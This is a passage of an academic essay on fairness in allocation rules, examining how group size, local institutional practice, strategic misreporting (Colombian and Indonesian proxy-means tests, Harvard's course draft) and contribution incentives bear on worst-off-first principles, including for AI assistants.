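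Games have also predicted real cooperation among people who depend on it. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that manage shared forests. They used a game to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had forests in better condition, partly because these members spent more time on patrol. The study did not assign people to groups at random, so other differences between the groups could explain some of this. But the participants were the forest users themselves, and in the game, much as in the forest, they had to decide whether to hold back for the common good when others might not.

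### Supporting a rule for everyone

How much someone gives away and which public rule they support are different questions. The dictator in a dictator game pays for every gift, while a voter who favours higher benefits has almost no chance of deciding the election and will share the cost with millions of others. Someone can give nothing to a charity collector and still vote for a generous welfare state. The weak correlations above are not direct evidence against the findings of the tree game or the student income experiments, because participants in those studies chose a rule.

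Evidence on this question is more favourable. In *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2017) gave a broad sample of Americans a series of dictator games in which the cost of giving varied. They could then measure separately how much people favoured themselves and how far they would reduce the total to make shares more equal. People who put more weight on equality were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012.

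In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries whether to redistribute earnings between two other people. Participants had no money at stake, so they were closer to someone judging a public rule. Their attitudes to redistribution were related to their views about fairness, but also to their beliefs about why some people earn more than others.

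Those beliefs are a problem for premise 2. The tree game assigns the fields at random, so players have no reason to think that the player in the sparse field deserves to be there. Voters, however, disagree about how much poverty is due to luck. Two people who both choose worst-off-first in the game could therefore take opposite sides on a welfare rule without either changing their principles. Supporting redistribution in general also does not imply supporting a particular rule, such as putting the worst-off first in a queue for housing.

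The direction of the veil's effect in the tree game is much more likely to hold elsewhere than the percentages are. Outside the laboratory, most people have a fair idea of whether they would gain or lose from a rule. An agency that wants to estimate support for worst-off-first among the people it serves should therefore give more weight to the control group, who knew their fields, than to the participants behind the veil.

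## Whether a principle keeps its meaning when the group grows

Premise 3 is that a principle keeps its meaning and its appeal in larger groups. This premise can be false even if everyone is honest and behaves exactly as they did in the game. Principles that lead to the same treatment of four people can lead to different treatment of twelve, so a choice made in a small group may not show which principle people were following.

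### One choice at different group sizes

Suppose the worst-off person has 4 units of well-being and everyone else has 9. The allocator can either raise the worst-off person to 9 or raise each of the others to 9.61. Helping the worst-off person adds 5 to the group's total, while helping the others adds 0.61 for each of them. If weighted priority is measured by the sum of the square roots of well-being, helping the worst-off person adds 1 (from 2 to 3), while helping the others adds 0.1 for each of them (from 3 to 3.1).

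| Number of others | Gain in total from helping them (against 5) | Gain in square roots from helping them (against 1) | Maximisation helps | Weighted priority helps | Worst-off-first helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.3 | Worst-off person | Worst-off person | Worst-off person |
| 8 | 4.88 | 0.8 | Worst-off person | Worst-off person | Worst-off person |
| 9 | 5.49 | 0.9 | The others | Worst-off person | Worst-off person |
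| 10 | 6.10 | 1.0 | The others | Tie | Worst-off person |
| 11 | 6.71 | 1.1 | The others | The others | Worst-off person |

With three others, all three principles favour the worst-off person, so a player's choice in a four-person game with these payoffs doesn't show which principle they follow. Someone who simply likes equality would make the same choice, since it leaves everybody with 9.

The more steeply weighted priority favours the worse-off, the larger the group must be before it switches. It switches at 13 others with the logarithm and at 20 with −1/w, the function used for the twenty hours of help. Worst-off-first never switches. A guaranteed floor set above 4 and up to 9 gives the same answer as worst-off-first at every group size, so adding people would not distinguish the two principles. To do that, the experimenter would have to start the worst-off person above the floor.

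The disagreement depends on how many people stand to gain on each side, not on size alone. If 1,000 people have 4 and 3,000 have 9, and the allocator can raise everyone in either group, all three principles still favour the worse-off group. A four-player game might be a reasonable model of a city where a quarter of residents are badly off, but it is a poor model of a health service deciding about a disease that affects one patient in ten thousand.

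The example also assumes that one decision can benefit all the others at once, as a change to a tax rule or a piece of software might. In the tree game, an hour of the assistant's work helps only one player, so adding more players with dense fields would not make an hour of work any more valuable.

A larger group also changes what people risk behind a veil of ignorance. With four players and one bad place, each has a one-in-four chance of getting it. Helping the others then gives a player 8.21 on average, compared with a guaranteed 9 from helping the worst-off person. In a group of ten, the average rises to 9.05. Someone who cared only about their own expected result would switch to helping the others at the same point as maximisation does. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, built a moral theory on this kind of reasoning. In his theory, people should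 make moral judgements about a social arrangement by imagining that they have an equal chance of being anyone in it, which leads them to favour the arrangement with the highest average utility.

If players in veil games choose worst-off-first partly to protect themselves in case they land in a bad position, support for it should fall as such positions become rarer. Support may fall less if players care mainly about fairness, as the explanations in the 2023 veil study suggest. That study always used four players, so it didn't test whether support changes with group size.

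### The dispute over small cases

Worst-off-first owes much of its standing to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which he argued for the difference principle, that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. In a 1973 critique, Harsanyi tested the principle on very small societies. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, while common sense favors the patient who would recover fully.

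Another case resembles the group-size example. A very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but society can pay for it only by denying other people higher education. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires the treatment no matter how many people are denied higher education.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle". It was not meant to settle how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. Rawls also distinguished maximin as a standard of fairness from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, which tells people to judge each option by its worst possible result. Part of Harsanyi's critique is that anyone who followed this rule would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a poor one in New York, because the flight to Chicago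 might crash. A person can reject this rule for their own decisions and still think that society should put the worst-off first.

Before his critique was printed, Harsanyi added a postscript calling Rawls's reply about scale "a singularly inept defense". A government can also face the antibiotic problem when it decides whether scarce medical staff should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. Harsanyi asked whether Rawls seriously believed that different moral principles apply once a situation involves more than some number x of people, and what could possibly determine x.

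The arithmetic above supports Harsanyi. Multiplying both groups of patients by 100,000 leaves their ratio unchanged, so maximisation and weighted priority give the same answers. But a defender of Rawls can reply that the boundary depends on the subject, not the number of people. Rawls's subject was the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution, property law, economy and other major institutions, and how they work together. These shape people's prospects from birth.

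According to Gabriel, Rawls's principles apply to a practice if society needs it to stop many separate transactions from adding up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing, or if it has a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances. One doctor's choice between two patients meets neither condition. But a national rule for rationing medical care may well meet at least one, so this reply does not answer Harsanyi's larger version of the case.

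Rawls had also warned against relying too heavily on counterexamples, since every theory is probably wrong somewhere and what matters is which one is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi accepted this for a theory's minor details but not for its most basic principle. He was still willing to use maximin as an approximation in tax policy, because it requires less detailed comparison of how much different people benefit from money. If a study based on maximin recommended a top tax rate of 50%, a utilitarian could conclude that the best rate was no higher and probably a little lower. Harsanyi and Rawls therefore came closest to agreeing about large economic institutions, which are least like a four-player game.

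Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, objected to exempting a principle from small-scale tests. He argued that people often judge small situations more reliably, because whole societies are too complicated for anyone to keep track of everything relevant. Anyone who thinks special principles apply to the basic structure of society has to say which of its features justify them.

The only reason Nozick could think of to discount small cases is that they have particular entitlements built in. A principle meant to be more fundamental than those entitlements will naturally conflict with them. But Nozick doubted that all entitlements are less fundamental than such a principle. People's claims to their own eyes do not seem to come from any institution, yet a rule that improves the position of the worst-off might require sighted people to give an eye to a blind person.

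This reason for discounting small cases barely applies to the tree game, where nobody had a prior claim to the assistant's help. Nozick thought people might plausibly agree to the difference principle for goods that fell from heaven like manna, if the amount depended on how they agreed to divide it, but he saw no reason to expect the same result for things particular people had made. On this view, the tree game is a better guide to sharing an AI assistant's time than to taxing wages.

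Nozick also pointed out that the difference principle can favor a different distribution when people leave the group. Suppose the allocator can give three people either 2, 6 and 20 units or 1, 10 and 12. Worst-off-first selects the first distribution because its smallest share is larger. If the person who gets the least in both distributions leaves, the choice is between 6 and 20 or 10 and 12. Worst-off-first now selects the second, although the options for the remaining two people haven't changed. A rule that looks right for four players may therefore treat the same four differently once they join a larger population.

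In *Nozick's "secret" macro-micro objection to Rawls*, Edward finds a further problem for Rawls in scattered passages of the same book. Rawls complained that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. Edward argues that the case for taking this distinction seriously rests on small examples, such as the wrong of killing one innocent person to benefit others. If small examples cannot count against the difference principle, Rawls should not be able to use them against utilitarianism. Rawls could use large examples instead, such as a constitution that permits slavery, but would then lose some of the most persuasive evidence for the complaint.

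### What follows for small games

If Rawls is right about scale, a small game tests a different principle from the difference principle, so the tree game, in which worst-off-first was popular, is not evidence for or against his theory. The student income experiments come somewhat closer to testing the difference principle because the distributions on offer described the income classes of a whole society, but the students were still deciding how to pay a group of five.

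If Harsanyi and Nozick are right that small cases count, then both the antibiotic case and the tree game count, and anyone who uses the game to support worst-off-first has to explain why the doctor should not follow that principle. Harsanyi also observed that the rival theories lead to similar answers in most everyday situations, so comparing them requires cases where their answers differ. Their answers do not differ in the four-person version of the example above. The tree game distinguished worst-off-first from maximisation, but participants had no option that would have distinguished worst-off-first from weighted priority.

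*The Idea of Small Justice* (Crowe, 2021) gives another reason for caution about combining a veil with a small group. Crowe thinks the veil is plausible mainly as a way of choosing institutions, and that people dealing directly with one another need more information about each other's lives. Two people considering marriage or an employment contract, for example, would decide badly if they ignored their own goals and everything they knew about each other. Similarly, four people sharing an assistant could normally ask who needs help and why, but a veil game removes that information.

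Crowe argues that just institutions are those that would develop from ethical dealings between people, repeated over a long time. This makes small-scale behaviour relevant to large institutions, but a single session among strangers contains almost none of that history.

### The mixed rules that institutions use

Many target systems are much larger than a game and much smaller than a society. Elster's *Local Justice* examines how institutions of this kind choose students for college, patients for transplants, workers for layoffs and men for the army. The term "local justice" refers to how these separate institutions distribute scarce goods and necessary burdens, usually in kind rather than in cash.

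*Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit* (Pies and Viebranz, 2007) sorts Elster's criteria into families. Some are egalitarian, such as equal shares, lotteries and taking turns. Others depend on time, such as queues, waiting lists and seniority, or on a person's status, such as age or place of residence. The remaining criteria are need, efficiency and merit. Institutions almost always combine several. Many Norwegian municipalities, for example, gave nursery teachers' children priority for nursery places, and some countries make it easier for registered organ donors to get a kidney.

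Need roughly corresponds to worst-off-first, and efficiency to maximisation. An institution that goes by need looks at how badly off people are now, while one that goes by efficiency looks at how much they would gain. The two principles often favour the same person. As Pies and Viebranz explain, they favour different people when the worst-off are too badly off to benefit much, as in the antibiotic case. Elster also noted that efficiency can mean several things even for a single kidney, which is part of the disagreement over units of benefit.

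Institutions often combine criteria by awarding points for each. Roth (1993), in a review of *Local Justice*, describes the American organ allocation system of the time, which awarded points for time on the waiting list and for medical criteria such as tissue type. Adding points fixes a rate of exchange between the criteria. If a company deciding on layoffs gives workers a point for each child, a tenth child protects a worker's job as much as a first. Elster showed that multiplying the scores instead can make the first child count for more. Under either rule, a large enough advantage on one criterion can outweigh a disadvantage on another, so both work more like weighted priority than like worst-off-first.

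Elster's classification, as Roth reports it, also helps explain when group size matters. In selection, an institution ranks the applicants and works down the list until the good runs out. In admission, it accepts everyone who passes a threshold. A thousand new applicants can push people out under selection, but they need not affect anyone under admission if there is enough for all who qualify. A third type, placement, matches people to different versions of a good, as when students get places on different courses. With more applicants, everyone may still get a place, but some may get a worse one.

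The same rule can also work differently when the balance of supply and demand changes. Elster found that adoption agencies used the same strict screening for disabled and minority infants as for the most sought-after babies. By excluding single parents, people over forty and poorer families, the agencies made it harder to find homes for children who already had fewer prospective parents.

Elster set out to describe what institutions do, not to justify it, and Roth notes that the research produced no concise set of organising principles. But the mixtures of principles that institutions use show how much is missing from a game with only two. A hospital that replaced its mixture with worst-off-first would have to decide what to do about waiting time, the chance of success and all the other factors in its old rule.

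### Where a middle-sized system belongs

A regional kidney programme with a few thousand patients fits Elster's description well, since it is a separate institution rationing a scarce good in kind. It is harder to decide whether the programme also belongs to Rawls's basic structure. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, describes how some scholars include only institutions with legal powers of coercion, while others include any institution with profound effects on people's lives. Rawls's own statements partly contradict each other. The kidney programme qualifies if profound effects are enough. If coercion is necessary, the answer is doubtful, because the programme forces nobody to do anything, but laws against buying kidneys leave patients with few alternatives.

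Other systems are easier to classify. Assigning seats on one university's courses is local justice, and its effects seem too limited to make it part of the basic structure. A national system of taxes and cash benefits is part of the basic structure on either account, but it is not the local justice that Elster studies.

It can be especially hard to tell whether Rawls's principles apply to AI systems, because a single company may use one rule for people across many institutions. Westerstrand holds all organisations that provide or deploy AI to these principles, partly because of their effects on people's lives. Gabriel makes a narrower claim about systems that influence matters such as welfare, credit and criminal justice. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because an assistant that helps office workers with spreadsheets has little effect on their life chances, while the same assistant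 would greatly affect people's life chances if a city used it to decide who gets public housing.

Even if the kidney programme does belong to the basic structure, the difference principle does not require it to give the next kidney to the sickest patient. The principle covers how a society's institutions together distribute what Rawls called primary goods, such as income and wealth. A society could satisfy it while its hospitals gave kidneys partly according to expected benefit. Anyone who wants to apply worst-off-first to the waiting list therefore needs a separate argument. In his reply to Harsanyi, Rawls explicitly declined to offer one for doctors choosing between patients.

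## Misreporting by people who want a larger share

In the tree game, the experimenters assigned the fields, so they knew which players had the sparse ones. A welfare agency has to find out who is worst off, usually by asking people who stand to gain from the answer. Premise 4, that the allocator knows each person's position, fails when the relevant facts are private information, known to the person but not to the allocator. Examples include earnings from casual work and how much a student wants a place on a course.

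### When lying pays

Suppose four people harvest 2, 4, 6 and 8 trees, and each knows only their own harvest. The allocator has 6 more trees and gives all of them to whoever reports the smallest harvest. If everyone is honest, the first person gets the 6 trees and ends up with 8. But the second person can report 1 instead of 4, get the 6 trees and end up with 10, which leaves the first person with 2.

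The allocator could follow worst-off-first more exactly by giving 4 trees to the first person and 2 to the second, so that the first three people all have 6. The second person would still gain by reporting 1, because they would then receive 3.5 trees instead of 2.

Under the all-or-nothing version, reporting 0 is never worse than telling the truth and is often better. If all four people report 0 and the allocator draws lots, each has a one-in-four chance of getting the help. The rule is still to help the worst-off, but in practice it has become a lottery. Even the first person, who is the worst off, has to lie to stay in the draw.

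The usual remedy is to check what people report. Suppose a liar who is caught loses the 6 trees and also pays a fine of 6. If the chance of being caught is p, the expected gain from lying is 6(1 − p) − 6p, or 6 − 12p, which is positive whenever p is below one half. In general, if the help is worth h and the fine is f, lying has a positive expected gain when p is less than h / (h + f).

| Fine, when the help is worth 6 trees | Lying pays if the chance of being caught is below |
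|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 18 | 25% |
| 54 | 10% |

Poor people cannot pay large fines, so the allocator cannot deter them with the large fines and few checks that look best in the table. The second person has only 4 trees to lose, so the allocator would have to catch at least 60% of such lies to deter them. Catching 43% would be enough to deter the person with 8 trees. Large fines also put honest people at risk. If auditors wrongly convicted 10% of honest applicants, a fine of 54 trees would wipe out the expected gain from an honest application.

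This arithmetic measures the temptation to lie but doesn't predict how many people will lie, because some won't even when they are sure to get away with it.

Maximisation tempts people to exaggerate how much they gain from help, whereas worst-off-first tempts them to look poor. In the earlier example with twenty hours of help, D can falsely claim to gain more from each hour than A. If the allocator believes this, D gets all twenty hours and the group's total falls from 280 trees to 220. Weighted priority uses both how poor people are and how much they gain, so the allocator has to check both.

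Equal shares gives people no reason to lie, because each of the four gets 1.5 trees whatever they report. But it ignores need, so the person with 8 trees gets as much as the person with 2. The smallest final harvest is 3.5 trees, which is less than the 4 that the all-or-nothing rule guarantees when everyone is honest, but more than the 2 that it leaves the first person when someone else lies successfully. An allocator that wants the smallest harvest to be as large as possible on average should use the all-or-nothing rule only if it can identify the worst-off person more than 75% of the time. Someone who believes in putting the worst-off first may therefore have good reason to choose equal shares when reports are unreliable.

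### What strategyproof rules rule out

A rule is strategyproof if the truth is always at least as good for each person as any other report, whatever everyone else reports. Let θ be a person's true situation, r any other report they could make, and R the reports of everyone else. The rule f is strategyproof if, for every person and for all values of θ, r and R,

u(f(θ, R); θ) ≥ u(f(r, R); θ)

where u(x; θ) is the value of outcome x to someone whose true situation is θ. The all-or-nothing rule fails this test because the second person, whose true harvest is 4, does better by reporting 1.

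Strategyproof rules are easy to find if they don't have to meet any other requirement. In lecture slides on voting, Shah gives two examples, a rule where one voter always decides and a rule where the same alternative always wins. Dividing equally resembles the second rule, since nobody's report affects the result.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows how hard it is to do better. Suppose voters choose one of at least three alternatives and may rank them in any order. Then no deterministic rule, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, can meet all of these conditions:

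- The rule is strategyproof.
- Every alternative wins under some set of rankings.
- No single voter always gets their first choice.

The theorem doesn't apply if any of its assumptions fails. With only two alternatives, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the one you like less can only help it to win. A rule that relies on chance can also be strategyproof, such as drawing one ballot at random and following it. The vote in the investment game avoided the problem in both ways, because it had only two referees to choose from and involved chance.

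The theorem is about choosing one outcome for everybody, but people dividing goods may care only about their own share. *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2010) describes a similar result for cases where each person receives several indivisible items and no money changes hands. Essentially the only rules that are both strategyproof and efficient are dictatorships, in which one person takes everything they want before the next person chooses anything. A rule is efficient here if no further exchange could benefit someone without making someone else worse off.

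These results show that somebody could gain by lying in some situation, but not how often this happens, how much people gain or whether they notice the opportunity. They also concern preferences, which an allocator can rarely check. An agency can sometimes check reported facts, such as income and household size, against other evidence. It may then be able to use a rule that is not strategyproof, provided its checks are good enough and the officials who carry them out are honest.

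### Officials and the cutoff in Colombia

In many developing countries, governments cannot check incomes against tax records because most people work informally. They often use a proxy-means test, which predicts how poor a household is from things an interviewer can ask about or see, such as its possessions and the materials of its house. Colombia introduced such a test, the Census of the Poor, in the 1990s. It gave each family a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or lower qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipalities interviewed the families and processed the answers.

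*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined about 18 million individual urban records from 1994 to 2003. At first, the scores showed no clear break at the cutoff of 47. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew in the following years.

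A recession in 1999 would not have produced a sharp break in the scores at 47, though it may have made more people poor. Camacho and Conover also calculated scores from the 1993, 1997 and 2003 national household surveys, which were not used to decide who got benefits, and found no such break. The formula itself does not produce an unusual number of scores just below the cutoff either.

Much of the cheating appears to have happened after the interviews. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Neighbours copying from one another could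 hardly have produced this. Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the score.

Local politicians had a reason to do this, because people who received health insurance might vote for them or their party. The break at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only among interviews from the six months before an election. Before officials had the formula, some had used the interviews themselves to win votes. Many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities carried out more of them around elections.

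Families may have cheated too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions and even borrowing and lending children. But the mass duplication of answers points to cheating by officials. A strategyproof rule would not have prevented this, because it removes a claimant's reason to lie but cannot stop a mayor's office from changing the claimant's answers. In the tree game and the investment game, the experimenters recorded everything and had no stake in who got the help.

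Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about 3 million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. The harm is harder to estimate. Lowering people's scores brought them into the programme without directly removing anyone else. Some of them may have been poor in ways that the formula missed, but any who got in through political connections instead used money that could have helped people in greater need.

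### Televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia's government also uses a proxy-means test, but it keeps the formula secret. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government to add questions to its 2015 targeting census, which covered 25 million households. In a randomly chosen group of the country's 34 provinces, interviewers asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, while in the others they asked how many rooms it had. A separate random draw determined whether they asked about mobile-phone SIM cards or the type of toilet.

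The researchers then looked at a different national survey, which the government did not use to decide who got benefits. About six months after the census, people in the provinces with the television question were 15% less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. That was a fall of 1.7 percentage points, in a country where about 11% of households reported owning one. A year later, the difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

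Banerjee and colleagues checked whether people had stopped buying televisions or had only stopped reporting them, using sales figures from a market research firm whose data covered 85 to 90% of the market for large flat screens. Sales did not fall. They would have had to drop by 61% to explain the change in the survey, and the researchers attribute at least 96% of that change to misreporting. Whether people change what they own or do to qualify for help is a separate question.

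Households could not know how much the television question mattered, and the government did not use any of the four new questions in its formula. But people seem to have had a rough idea of which answers would help them qualify if it did. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that if the formula had included the new questions, many households that owned a television would have raised their chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points by denying it. Lying about the other items would have raised it by between 3.5 and 7 points. A television is also easier to hide than a room or a toilet.

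This experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect than the Colombian records, because the researchers assigned the questions at random. But it measures lying less directly, because it shows what people reported in a later survey, where a lie could not get them benefits, rather than what they told interviewers for the targeting census, where a lie might have. Lies in general surveys can still distort the poverty rates that governments calculate from them.

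Comparing the two studies cannot show whether Indonesia's secret formula reduced cheating, because the Colombian study looked for altered official records while the Indonesian one measured households' answers. The studies do show that an allocator can receive false information from both the people it serves and its own staff.

### Course choices at Harvard

No inspector could check which courses students at Harvard Business School really wanted. Each year, about 900 second-year students needed places on ten courses each. They submitted rankings, and a computer assigned each student one course per round for ten rounds. It put the students in a random order for the first round and reversed the order for each round after that. On each student's turn, it assigned the highest-ranked course on their list that still had a free place.

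A small example, adapted from Budish and Cantillon, shows how to manipulate this draft. Three students each take two of four courses, and each course has two places.

| Student | True ranking, from most to least wanted |
|---|---|
| Ana | Finance, Marketing, Law, History |
| Ben | Marketing, Finance, Law, History |
| Carla | Finance, Law, History, Marketing |

If everyone is honest, Ana and Carla take both places in Finance in the first round, so Ben gets Marketing and Law. Suppose Ben puts Finance first instead. He then has a two-thirds chance of a place in Finance, and Marketing will still be free in the second round. If he misses Finance, he gets Marketing and Law as before. He loses nothing by lying, but if he gets Finance, he takes the place from someone who wanted it most.

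Before the draft, the school had polled students on their five favourite courses. Budish and Cantillon treated these answers as honest and compared them with the rankings students submitted two months later. Demand had changed significantly for 49% of courses, and the most oversubscribed courses mostly moved up in the rankings. In another poll the following January, when the ranking no longer affected anyone's timetable, demand differed from the first poll for only 16% of courses. Most of the earlier change therefore seems to have been tactical.

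They then simulated how the 456 students who answered the first poll would have fared under different conditions. The strategyproof alternative was a random serial dictatorship, in which students go in random order and each picks all ten courses at once.

| Outcome | Draft, if everyone were honest | Draft, with the rankings students submitted | Random serial dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get their favourite course | 83% | 60% | 47% |
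| Average rank of a student's ten courses (5.5 is the best possible) | 7.76 | 8.35 | 8.94 |

Manipulation clearly did harm. After the draft, about 84% of students could have joined exchanges that made everyone involved better off. But the strategyproof rule, a dictatorship, did worse still. Students near the front of the order took their tenth course before others had received their first, and their gain was usually smaller than the loss to students near the end. About 29% of students got all ten of their favourite courses under the dictatorship, compared with about 1% under the draft, but over 17% got courses with an average rank worse than 12, again compared with about 1%.

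The comparison depends on assumptions about how students value a set of courses, because the data contain only rankings of individual courses. If students are risk-neutral and each step down the ranking lowers a course's value to them by the same amount, 81% do better under the draft and 19% under the dictatorship. Without such assumptions, Budish and Cantillon could not say which rule any student would prefer.

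In the published version of the study, Budish and Cantillon (2012) also designed a new draft to reduce the harm from manipulation. Students report their real preferences, and a computer works out the best tactics for each of them. In simulations, the results fell between those of a draft with honest reporting and those of the draft as students actually used it.

Honesty is therefore valuable because it helps an allocator reach good outcomes, and a rule that secures honesty but allocates too poorly can leave people worse off. The Harvard result is a weaker guide to a welfare office, though. Most of the business students were good at tactics, and the school gave them figures on which courses were oversubscribed. Welfare applicants differ much more in education and in the help they can get with a form. A rule that can be manipulated may favour the people who understand it best, and they are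 unlikely to be the worst off.

### Mistakes under rules that reward honesty

Some people lie even when they cannot gain by it. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, studied highly educated applicants who ranked the positions they wanted. The matching procedure, deferred acceptance, was strategyproof for the applicants, and the organisers had told them so in many ways. Some programmes offered the same position with and without funding. The funding came with no conditions, and applicants knew that nobody would publish their rankings. Yet many ranked the unfunded position above the funded one in the same programme.

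These applicants had no obvious way to gain from misreporting, and they risked losing money. Perhaps they thought that asking for less would improve their chances, as it might in an ordinary job application. The mistake was more common among weaker applicants. If the same is true elsewhere, a strategyproof rule could still disadvantage people who are already behind, because they would be more likely to misreport needlessly.

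An allocator that uses a strategyproof rule should not assume that its data are accurate. Honest reporting is in people's interest under such a rule, but they may misunderstand it or not believe the explanation. A very simple rule, such as equal shares, has an advantage because people can see for themselves that a false report won't change what they get.

### Publishing the rule

People have good reasons to want to see the rules they live under. A family that has lost its health insurance cannot tell whether an official made a mistake unless it knows how the score works, and voters cannot approve or reject a formula they have never seen. But the Colombian case suggests that publishing a formula's details can make it easier to exploit, and Banerjee and colleagues note that governments almost always keep the exact formulas of their proxy-means tests secret.

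In Indonesia, only a few staff members in Jakarta know the formula, and this secrecy gives outsiders little chance of noticing an error or a political favour. Camacho and Conover could detect cheating in Colombia partly because they knew the cutoff and could recalculate the scores. They also found some evidence of less manipulation in municipalities with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation, although these relationships were weak. Having the formula made it easier for officials to cheat, though public scrutiny may have increased the risk of doing so.

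Colombia's government wrote a new questionnaire for its second census, which began in 2003, and kept the new formula secret. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover cite research that found that individuals still manipulated the second census.

A government can compromise between full secrecy and full disclosure by publishing the principle and the questions but not the weight of each answer. Indonesia does something close to this. Officials hold meetings to explain the purpose of the census, and anyone who takes part can see what it asks. A government could also let independent auditors inspect the formula, or publish each formula once it is out of use. Publishing old formulas works only if the next one is different enough. In Indonesia, 26 of the 29 questions about assets in the 2011 census appeared again in 2015.

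Another option is to use only facts that are hard to hide, such as the number of rooms in a house. This allows more openness but may make the test less accurate. An Indonesian test of this kind would have to leave out flat-screen televisions because they are easy to hide, even though Banerjee and colleagues note that people are likely to see them as a sign of a wealthy household.

The conflict is smallest for strategyproof rules, because publishing them gives nobody a reason to lie. It is much greater for worst-off-first, because the allocator has to identify who is worst off, which gives everyone else a reason to pretend to be.

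Keeping the formula secret also limits what the tree game can show about public approval. Participants seem to have responded partly to the wording of the principle, and people can approve of helping "the most disadvantaged" without approving of a secret calculation that decides who they are. An agency with a secret formula can claim support for the principle, but it needs separate evidence that people would accept the formula.

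### Feedback to AI systems

Developers of AI systems often ask people to rate or compare a system's answers, then train it to produce more of what the raters prefer. If the system also distributes help among the raters, they have a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose an AI tutor has 100 hours to divide between beginners and advanced students, and five people report how many hours the beginners should get. Their real preferences are 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70. If the developer uses the average, the beginners get 44 hours. The person who wants 70 can report 100 and raise the average to 50. The others can exaggerate too. If the two people who want the fewest hours for beginners report 0 and the two who want the most report 100, the average is 48. The outcome then depends largely on who is willing to exaggerate.

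Using the median removes this temptation. The median is 40 with honest reports and stays at 40 after all of these exaggerations. Someone who wants more than the median can move it only by reporting a number below it, which would move it further from what they want. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which allows people to rank the alternatives in any order. The argument here assumes that each person has one preferred number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it.

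The median has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to put the worst-off first. If the two people who ask for the most hours are beginners about to fail the course, they get the same 40 hours as if they had only a mild preference. As with equal shares, the developer has made lying pointless by ignoring information that the principle requires. Real training also involves more than choosing one number, because an answer can be better or worse in many ways at once, and the argument for the median does not automatically extend to such cases.

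A user whose ratings affect their own share of help has an obvious reason to distort them, while a contractor who rates answers for a system they will never use has little reason to do so. In the investment game, the researchers trained their simulated players on the contributions of earlier participants, who had no reason to play tactically to influence a rule that would not apply to them. If a real service kept learning from the people it served, a rich participant could hold back contributions for a while so that the system would learn that rich people contribute only when they get a larger share.

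## How a sharing rule changes what people contribute over time

Premise 5 is that the rule does not shrink the amount available to share. This can be false even if the rule stays the same and everyone is honest, because people who know how the allocator will divide things may work less or put less back into the shared pool.

The tree game could not have shown this, because it ended after one harvest and the assistant's time did not depend on what anyone did. A one-round game in which players contribute first would show part of the effect, since players who know the rule can anticipate it. But only a game with many rounds, each starting where the last one ended, would show what people do once they learn that contributing doesn't benefit them, or what happens to those who receive so little that they have nothing left to contribute.

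### A pool that players have to refill

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) describe a game of this kind in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*. Four players depend on a pool that starts with 200 coins. In each round, a rule divides the pool among them, and each player decides how much of their share to return. Returned coins grow by 40%, but the pool cannot hold more than 200. Players have only what the rule gives them, unlike in the earlier investment game, where every player received a new endowment each round.

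A full pool can last indefinitely if players return five-sevenths of it, about 71%, because 1.4 × 5/7 = 1. The group then keeps about 57 coins per round. If the players keep everything in the first round, they get 200 coins and the game ends. Returning five-sevenths takes four rounds to earn them more (229 coins, compared with 171 after three), so emptying the pool would look like the best policy in a one-round game.

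The three hand-made rules all use the same formula:

offer to player i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C

R is the number of coins in the pool, cᵢ is the number player i returned in the previous round, and C is the total that all four players returned in that round. Setting w to 1 divides the pool equally, setting it to 0 makes shares proportional to what players returned, and setting it to 0.5 mixes the two.

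Below the cap, each returned coin adds 1.4 coins to the next pool. Under equal division, the person who returned it gets a quarter of that, or 0.35 coins. Under proportional division, they get all 1.4. The mixed rule gives them 0.875, which is less than the coin they gave up. The proportional rule is therefore the only one under which players who look just one round ahead gain by returning coins.

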